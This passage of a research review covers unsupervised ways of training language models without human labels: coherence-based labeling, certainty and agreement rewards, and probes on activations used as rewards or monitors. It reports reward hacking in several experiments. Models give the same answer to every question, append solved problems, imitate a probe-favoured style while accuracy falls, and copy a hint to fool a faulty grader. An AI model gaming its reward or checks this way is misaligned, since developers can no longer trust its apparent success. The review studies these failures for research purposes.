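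For example, the table compares four ways to label these claims: (a) 17 + 25 = 42, (b) 17 + 25 = 32, (c) 6 × 7 = 42 and (d) 6 × 7 = 48. It uses α = 1 and invented probabilities. Within each row, all four labels have the same probability to keep the sums short.

| Labels for a, b, c, d | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
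| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

Labeling everything "True" is the easiest pattern to predict, but it produces two contradictions. The last two rows have no contradictions, so checking logical consistency alone would not rule them out. In the third row, the model might infer that "True" means "wrong", but that goes against the word's usual meaning. The labels in the last row follow no rule the model recognizes.

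Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches for a good one:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples.
2. It picks an example, which may or may not have a label already, and chooses the label the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labeling the conflicting examples and takes the one with the best score.
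4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and declines toward 0.01. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 0.5 95% of the time at T = 10, but almost never at T = 0.01. It can therefore recover from bad initial labels while T is still high. On one dataset, starting with all labels wrong reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

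### Results on four tasks

The finished labels serve as ordinary training data. Wen and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.1 models, using about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each of three main tasks: checking solutions to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers (Alpaca). In a fourth task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man wrote. The researchers chose this task because pretrained models are already much better at it than people, not because they wanted to improve the skill. On this task, the model's own labels gave much better results than human annotators' labels.

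The table gives the percentage of test examples that models got right after fine-tuning on different labels. The reference labels are the benchmark's own answers or, for Alpaca, human judgments. The last column gives the accuracy of the best Contrast-Consistent Search probe.

| Task | Model's own labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
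| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

The model's own labels came within about a point of the reference labels on three tasks and beat them on Alpaca. They also beat GPT-4o's labels on all four tasks, even though GPT-4o had been trained extensively on human feedback.

Removing the check for contradictions made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always led the search to give every example the same label.

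### A reward model for Claude

The original method requires all the labeled examples to fit in one prompt, so it can't handle long texts. Examples from the data Anthropic uses to train Claude can be thousands of tokens long, so the team developed a version that replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. The model first labels every example, and a program resolves contradictions in favor of the most confident label. The program then splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all parts but one, and has that copy relabel the remaining part. Repeating this makes the labels easier to predict from each other.

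In June 2025, Wen and colleagues reported that a reward model trained on labels from a model's own consistency judgments outperformed one trained on human labels. They used it to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and another Claude model judged this assistant's answers better than those of its human-supervised counterpart.

The advantage disappears in the latest version of the work, which uses the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The team trained two assistants for 250,000 episodes each, one with each kind of reward model. The assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants, so the results don't directly show which one people would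 prefer.

The reward models' own test results depended on the number of human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, training on 5,000 of the model's own labels gave results 6% better than training on 512 human labels, but worse than training on 5,000 human labels. The method draws out what a model already knows, so it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

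Internal Coherence Maximization uses the model's output probabilities, whereas a probe uses its activations. It also produces all the labels before the assistant's training begins. As with a frozen reader, the assistant can't change the network that produced the labels, but it can still exploit errors in the reward model, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

### Which parts of the method matter

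Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important ingredient. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this by building simpler methods that don't calculate it. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the scores of a model given no examples and the same model given correctly labeled ones. If those scores are 50% and 70%, a method that reaches 66% closes 80% of the gap.

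Prompts containing examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the task. The labels contain no information, but the examples still show the model the task and the answer format. The best simple method also used bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next, and removed contradictions. It closed 83–100% of the gap with prompts and 91–99% with fine-tuning.

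This suggests that there is little need for a compute-intensive search. Mutual predictability may still be useful, because bootstrapping chooses new labels that fit the existing ones and may increase it indirectly. In a comment on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the forum post that announced the method, a mentor of the follow-up project wrote that they had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the work, thought that consistency mattered much more, along with the word that names the concept in the prompt, such as "truthfulness".

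Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original experiments. On TruthfulQA, the check for contradictions used the benchmark's answers. One question asks for the largest European city that isn't a national capital, and its possible answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Since all three are wrong, the check forced the model to give them the same label. A model that labeled London as incorrect would therefore label the other two correctly, so the 90.9% on this task may be too high. The prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have made the untrained models look worse than they were. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model, while Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%.

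An attempt to reproduce the original results with the published code failed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would require knowing the right answers, which the method is supposed to do without. The search is also slow, because each new label requires checking all the earlier ones. Labeling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

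The simple methods stopped matching fine-tuning on correct labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000. Accuracy with correct labels rose by around 10 percentage points, probably because so much data teaches the model new things. Most of the simple methods didn't improve at all, and some collapsed to an accuracy of 50–55%. The collapse happened when the model kept producing new labels for itself during training, and producing all the labels once beforehand prevented it. Nobody has reported how Internal Coherence Maximization performs at this size.

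### Coherent labels and true labels

Coherence seems to make labels more useful, even if searching for it directly is unnecessary. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used the method to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a US political party. On a survey of American political opinion, prompts with the model's own labels gave 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for prompts with labels from the actual survey. On an international survey, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%.

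The team then changed some of the model's labels at random, keeping their accuracy the same but making them less coherent. Performance fell by about eight percentage points on both surveys. On the international survey, the altered labels worked no better than giving the model no examples. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect on their own tasks. A likely reason is that a model's natural mistakes follow a pattern, so they leave the rule intact, while random mistakes obscure it.

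These results also support Farquhar and colleagues' warning. The same method can recover the opinions of Democrats or Republicans, depending on which group the prompt describes, and where the parties disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. Favoring coherent beliefs can therefore mean favoring false ones. This also suggests that a model trained on coherent mistakes would learn them more thoroughly than random ones.

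Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the information in such labels comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under the pretrained model:

coherence = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Answers are coherent if the model can describe them briefly, given what it learned from its training text. Qiu and colleagues prove that preferring such answers gives the highest guaranteed accuracy among methods of this type, provided the model is the best available approximation to the process that generates the true answers. The supervision therefore comes from the pretraining data, so the method should do badly where that data is a poor guide.

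Unlike this formula, Internal Coherence Maximization conditions every label on all the others, including later ones. The difference can matter when false claims support each other. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.895 to two claims both being true, 0.095 to both being false, and 0.005 to each of the two mixed cases. Under Qiu's formula, the true pair is more than nine times as probable as the false pair. But if we condition each claim on the other, each true label has probability 0.994 and each false label has probability 0.95. The products are 0.99 for the true pair and 0.90 for the false pair, so the false pair scores almost as well. Qiu and colleagues note a similar debate in philosophy, where some object that beliefs which all support each other may be circular.

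### Concepts that are not salient

Wen and colleagues state that their method can find only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning concepts that stand out in what it has learned. For example, if someone personally prefers poems about the sun, the method can't discover that preference and labels the poems no better than chance, because nothing the model has learned would lead it to group them that way.

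Everyday morality appears to be salient enough for this method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to four pretrained models. On a collection of everyday moral judgments, the labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time. On the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% to 86%. On the benchmark's questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, it improved less, from 52% to 60%, and the 70-billion-parameter version improved from 76% to 82%. These questions are the closest to wellbeing, and FAR AI used the same benchmark to test text embeddings.

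Mahbub and colleagues found that the method also works unevenly across groups. It improved predictions of opinions in Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria or Russia, and worsened them for Brazil. On three of four datasets, one of the smallest models they tested, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with its own labels than with no examples. For groups that are rare in the training text, they recommend asking people about the questions where the model's labels fit together least well. This worked better than collecting the same number of human answers to arbitrary questions.

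Even when the intended concept is salient, a method can pick up a more salient one instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

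The problem was worse with real political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception was a method that combines many probes, but it failed a similar test with online comments.

Two other tests used conditions that are common in practice. In one, the methods had to detect malicious computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75. A probe fitted with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 on a large model but only 0.67 on a small one. The other test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no correct answer, and the methods assigned about as much confidence to the political answers as to the mathematical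 ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up labeling every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with bootstrapping, which needs less compute, and did not test any method that fine-tunes the model. Internal Coherence Maximization itself might do somewhat better, but nothing obvious would stop it from labeling statements by a political viewpoint that is coherent and more salient than the facts. Researchers could detect the failures in these tests because they had the right answers, but the same failures could go unnoticed on the questions these methods are meant for, where nobody has the answers.

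## Confidence and predicted correctness as rewards for reasoning

Other researchers compute a new reward at every training step from how certain the model is of its own answers, rather than labeling examples before training. They mostly use mathematics problems with known solutions, and they use the solutions only to measure accuracy. This lets them see when the reward rises without the answers improving.

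### Measuring certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward self-certainty, which measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. At each position it is

self-certainty = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · pⱼ)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. The reward is the average over the whole answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy instead:

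entropy = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The table shows both measures for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Unlike entropy, which weights each token by its probability, self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model assigns to the unlikely ones.

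A third kind of reward is based on agreement among finished answers rather than on these probabilities. *TTRL* (2025) samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. For example, if five of eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 10, each 12 gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the total, which in this example is 5/8 for 12, 2/8 for 15 and 1/8 for 10. To limit the damage from confident mistakes, it drops questions on which the answers are very scattered or nearly unanimous.

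These rewards use output probabilities or finished text, so they don't require a probe. But training changes the network that produces the signal, as it does with a live reader.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy in percent on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
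|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Agreement | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly less well than rewarding correct answers on mathematics, but it also improved programming, which the training did not cover. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreement among its answers, which roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems. On two of three training sets, this matched training on correct answers.

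Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. Training on self-certainty raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training the model had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the early gains in its experiments to better instruction-following, and reports little benefit for models that had already learned to follow instructions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful gains after only 10 training steps, which is too few to teach a model much mathematics.

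### What happens with longer training

Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its starting point. The models also became less likely to use words that often introduce a correction, such as "but" and "wait". Models tend to be uncertain when they write such words, so rewarding certainty discourages them from reconsidering.

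Zhao and colleagues reported that training with self-certainty was stable, including on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose accuracy on MATH rose from 43.6% to 47.6%. In October 2026, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* described runs with the same Llama model and with Qwen3-1.7B in which self-certainty rose while MATH accuracy fell to zero. Differences in training settings may explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues' method also broke down immediately on larger models, and they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers to fix it.

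Agreement fails more obviously as a reward. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after 400 to 600 steps on their largest training set, which had about 17,000 problems, and then collapse just as the reward jumped. The model had started writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward because all the answers agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from step 846 of training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a wheel.

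*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five certainty and agreement rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five raised accuracy and then lowered it, but the model failed differently depending on the reward. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens give 0.35 and a hundred give 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Accuracy declined most slowly with the self-certainty and agreement rewards. Even with the most stable settings found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

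They explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training makes the model surer of whatever it already preferred. Let p be the probability of the most common answer. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for an agreement reward raises it to

new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.4 and β = 1, the new probability is 0.64. If each later round measures drift from the policy produced by the previous round, p rises to 0.83 and then to 0.93. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but the formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Penalizing drift from the original model would stop the process at 0.64 if β stayed at 1. Shafayat and colleagues used β = 0.001, which makes the optimal p almost 1.

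When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in its first choice. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found competition problems that a model could solve by majority vote before training but not afterward, and attributed this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

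### Limits on the collapse

Whether training collapses depends on the number of problems. In He and colleagues' tests, agreement training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. They consider the method reasonably safe for adapting a model to a small set of questions, such as the 40 problems in one competition they tested. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that an update on one problem also shifts the model's answers to others, and that with enough problems these shifts add up to a preference for the same answer to every problem. Removing the direction these shifts share prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory can rank runs by risk, but its predictions of whether a run would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

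Another approach is to make it harder for a model to agree with itself without solving the problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also compares answers across rephrased versions of a question. On three Qwen models, its votes stayed accurate while the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply. Rephrasing makes collapse harder to reach, but a model that gives the same answer to every question would still agree with itself and earn the highest reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when voting can replace checked answers and still describes the question as unsettled.

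In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. Around step 100, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable over the same period when the current policy measured certainty instead. The later collapses in other studies suggest that updating the measure during training prevents this trick but does not solve the underlying problem. When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as a differentiable loss, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed, whereas training with a policy gradient was reliable.

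The collapse could help developers choose which model to train. He and colleagues trained seven models on agreement until almost none of the rewards were accurate. The models that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test needs no correct answers and used less than a fifth of the tokens that ordinary training would.

### Random rewards

Higher scores after training don't prove that the reward carried information about correctness. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model's scores on two competitions still improved.

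Random rewards are a more extreme control. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition.

One explanation is that Qwen had seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Another explanation is clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, which may favor whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues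 that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. A third possibility is that stronger models benefit because more of their answers are already right.

Memorized answers can't fully explain why random rewards improve accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained one version with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the training prompts left out the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Typical gains are much smaller, averaging at most 13.7 points in a related experiment, but the result shows that training can bring out an existing skill without any information about which answers are right.

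This weakens the evidence from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Shafayat and colleagues used throughout, because some of its early improvement might have happened regardless of the votes. The evidence for self-certainty is stronger because Zhao and colleagues ran the random control on Qwen2.5-3B, and it severely damaged the model. A convincing test needs to include that control on the same model and use a benchmark written after the model was trained.

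### A correctness probe as the reward

A probe trained to detect correct answers might be a safer reward than certainty, which is only indirectly related to correctness. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student report for a Stanford course. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that reaches a target number using each of three or four given numbers once. They first trained the model in the ordinary way, with a program that checks the equations. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning then detected correct answers with an AUC of 0.98 on new puzzles.

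They then trained the model for another 100 steps with the probe's readout as the only reward. The probe read a copy of the model that they updated to the latest version each round. Nothing looked wrong for about the first 30 steps, but over the full run the average readout rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

In a second run, which started from a less trained model, the policy learned to exploit writing style. Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to have an orderly style, with phrases such as "step by step" and "therefore". All of the policy's answers contained at least three of seven such markers, compared with 15% of the ordinarily trained model's answers, and the markers no longer predicted correctness. For example, when asked to reach 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the policy offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

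Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's direction began to influence the model's behavior. After the first run, steering along this direction gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than steering in a random direction, but only 1.6 points higher than no steering. Most of the 8.3-point gap therefore came from the random direction lowering accuracy. The evidence is also weak because there were only about 100 test cases.

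He and colleagues had more success on Countdown by asking the model to check its own equations in writing and rewarding the ones it approved. These rewards became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the model kept improving. Their models were larger, so the comparison isn't exact, but a likely reason for the better result is that checking an equation requires looking at the arithmetic, while the probe could rely on style.

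### The probe as a baseline

A probe can assist training without being the reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using its readouts, instead of the average reward, as the baseline that a policy gradient subtracts:

score of an answer = checked reward − average readout for the other answers

The baseline doesn't depend on the answer it adjusts, so it changes how noisy the updates are but not which answers they favor on average. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for inflating the readout. Yeung and Ramaswamy call this design safe on theoretical grounds, but they never ran it.

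*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, May 2026) uses a similar design. Programs check the answers and supply the reward. A linear probe predicts the average reward on each prompt from the model's activations and entropy. The model writes two answers, and the prediction from each is the baseline subtracted from the other's reward. Suppose the first answer is right and its activations predict 0.8, while the second is wrong and its activations predict 0.7. The first gets a score of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the second gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If each answer supplied its own baseline, a correct answer that looked correct would earn almost no credit, which would bias training.

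The benefit comes from needing fewer answers per prompt. For a fixed total of B answers, with m per prompt, the variance of an update is

variance = (W + m · D) / B

where W is the variation among answers to the same prompt and D is the variation between prompts. If W = D = 1, going from eight answers per prompt to two cuts the variance from 9/B to 3/B, provided the baseline is equally good. On Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, across mathematics, code, science and three other areas, this method outperformed DAPO, a strong existing method that uses eight answers per prompt, and its updates were less noisy. Choi and colleagues keep refitting the probe as the model changes. If it became inaccurate, training would get noisier, but the goal would stay the same.

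Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested two designs that kept the checking program. One multiplied the program's reward by the readout, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The other used the probe to choose which four of eight answers the model would learn from. Neither design caused a collapse or significantly improved accuracy.

### When checking the output is enough

A probe might also detect a model exploiting a flaw in its reward. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with a faulty grader that also accepted one particular wrong number. The model didn't exploit the fault until its prompts included that number as a hint and an example of copying it. Within about five steps, it copied the hint every time and its accuracy fell from 64% to zero. A probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but simply comparing the answer with the hint was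 right every time. The probe's AUC was only 0.565 before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful.

The researcher then required the model to write out its steps, hoping it would disguise its cheating well enough that only a probe could catch it. The model learned to do the arithmetic instead. The experiment used one tiny model on one task, so it doesn't show that stronger models would behave the same way.

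When a program can easily check the answer, an internal signal adds little as a reward or an alarm, but it can still save work. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0% when they used it only to pick the best of 16 finished answers. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* guides a search for solutions with a probe that tracks whether each new paragraph improves the chance of success. A probe is more useful as a reward when checking is slow or expensive. Developers still need to check some answers, because in the Countdown experiment the readout alone would have looked like near-perfect success.

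## Rewarding factual claims with probes on a frozen model

Checking a biography takes much longer than checking an equation with a program, because it means looking up dozens of names and dates. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, had a larger model do this checking once and then trained probes to reproduce its verdicts. They used the probes to reward Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, for correcting or withdrawing its own false claims. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, though most of the reduction depends on probes that keep monitoring the model as it writes.

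### Labels from one round of fact-checking

The team asked Gemma about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Each question ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, which makes fabricated details more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, split the answers into about 5 million checkable claims and searched the web for evidence. It checked each claim twice, and the team treated a claim as undecided if the two verdicts differed. Gemini found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported.

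Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts, again using web search. Gemma defended 39% of these claims. It tried to correct 48%, but only 15% of the corrections succeeded. It retracted the other 13%, which didn't require a replacement claim, and 69% of the retractions were good.

These verdicts are the probes' only source of outside knowledge. Gemini's work is spread over the millions of readings the probes later make, each of which takes little compute. But a probe can't look anything up, so it can tell true claims from false ones only if Gemma's activations already differ between them.

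Prasad and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why a model might state a claim that its own activations mark as doubtful. Gemma may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since models also write fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers, since facts are hard to check during training. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write.

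### One false claim, step by step

In an answer about the actress Grace Kelly, Gemma wrote that she staged amateur plays at her family's estate, "Kylemore Manor". There was no such estate. During training, a claim like this goes through five steps:

1. A localization probe estimates, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it. This marks where the claim about the estate begins and ends.
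2. A classification probe reads the activations across the whole claim and estimates the probability that it is false. If the readout is at least 0.7, the system flags the claim.
3. The policy receives the answer up to that point in a separate prompt, which presents it as a student's work. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation. It does this 32 times for each flagged claim.
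4. The original Gemma grades each continuation in words. It checks whether the text is readable, reads as if the same author had noticed the mistake, does what the policy chose to do, and is specific enough.
5. One of two reward probes estimates the probability that the continuation succeeded. One probe handles corrections and the other handles retractions.

In the continuation that Prasad and colleagues print, the model generates the claims that there was no Kylemore Manor and that Kelly instead trained at a drama academy in New York. A retraction might contain only a statement that the model doesn't recognize the estate and advice that the reader check.

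The localization probe is a small four-layer network. The other three are attention probes, which extend the linear probe to a whole passage. In simplified form, the classification probe computes

readout = sigmoid(w · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ))

Each v is a transformed version of the activations at one token. The weights a sum to 1 and emphasize the most relevant tokens. On held-out examples, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, and the other three probes each had 0.88. The correction probe distinguishes five outcomes, including a fix that introduces a new error, but only the probability of a complete fix counts toward the reward.

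The checks in words act roughly like factors that multiply the probe's readout, as the table shows.

| Continuation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Too vague, or mentions "the student" or "the grader" | 0 |
| Does something other than what the policy chose | 0 |
| Correction | Readout, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, with a maximum of 0.65 if the replacement is not specific enough |
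| Retraction | 0.65 × (readout − λ), with the part in brackets kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

The number λ prevents the policy from retracting everything, which is easier than finding the right answer. It starts at 0 and changes at each step by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4). If 60% of the continuations are retractions, λ rises by 0.04, and the reward for each retraction then falls.

Suppose the policy corrects the claim about Kylemore Manor and the correction probe returns 0.8. The reward is 0.8, or 0.65 if the correction fails the stricter check for specificity. Now suppose the policy retracts the claim instead, the retraction probe returns 0.9, and λ is 0.1. The reward is then 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. A policy gradient then uses the rewards of all 32 attempts to update the policy.

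Training lasted 360 steps with 32,768 continuations each, or about 12 million in total. All four probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not the policy. The team also applied a light KL penalty and replaced its reference model with the current policy every 192 steps.

The results at intermediate steps show why λ was necessary. After 60 steps, the policy was repairing 53% of the false claims that the monitor caught, nearly all by retracting them. By step 96, the success rate had dropped to 31%, presumably because λ had made retractions less rewarding. By step 360, it had recovered to 52%, about the same as at step 60, but about a third of the successes were now corrections.

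### Where the 58% comes from

When people use the trained model, the localization and classification probes scan the answer as the model writes it, and the policy's corrections and retractions go directly into the text. For the main result, the policy writes 32 continuations for each flagged claim. The system picks the most common action among them, then uses the continuation with the highest readout for that action.

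The table gives the average number of false claims per answer, as judged by Gemini and averaged over three random seeds.

| System | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained policy, with nothing inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained policy, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, counting repaired claims as resolved | 7.4 |

The first drop accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Training rewarded only the short continuations, so the policy's ordinary writing became more accurate as a side effect.

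Inserting repairs into the text contributes the largest part, 35 points. Catching a false claim early prevents others that would have built on it, and Prasad and colleagues think the repairs also make the model more careful for the rest of the answer. The answers contain slightly fewer claims, about 59 compared with 64, but at the original error rate this would remove only about one false claim per answer, out of a total drop of nearly eight (from 17.5 to 9.6).

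The last 13 points come from the repairs. The monitor flags about 5.4 of the 9.6 false claims that remain in an answer, and the policy successfully repairs 3.1 of those. But the monitor also flags about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the policy corrects or retracts nearly all of them, probably because the reward rules give it nothing for maintaining a claim. The 58% figure accounts for this damage. Before training, Gemma maintained 29–44% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged.

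Much of the improvement doesn't require training. The original Gemma, with the same monitor and its own repairs inserted, already made 31% fewer false claims. The trained policy made 57% fewer with a single continuation per flagged claim, and choosing among 32 added only about one point. The monitor matters far more than this choice, because without it the trained policy makes only 10% fewer false claims.

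### Costs and alternatives

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, counting only search fees of $35 per thousand requests. Running the reward probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors and cost $3,818. In their announcement, they give a lower figure of about $2,500 for the whole run.

None of these figures includes Gemini's original labeling, which would have cost roughly $60,000 at the same price, with one search fee per request. Including it reduces the saving on a single run from the ninetyfold that the other figures imply to about fivefold. The saving would grow with every further run that used the same probes.

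Asking Gemma to rate the repairs itself would be even simpler, so the team had the original Gemma write 256 repairs for each flagged claim and rate them from 1 to 10. A single unselected repair succeeded 17% of the time. Choosing by Gemma's ratings raised this to 22%, while choosing by the probes' readouts raised it to 34%. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about the quality of repairs that its ratings lack. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model hallucinate more.

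The team also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data used to train the two reward probes. With the monitor and inserted repairs, this reduced false claims by 39%, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. It did not reduce false claims in the model's ordinary writing. This comparison used only one seed.

### Side effects

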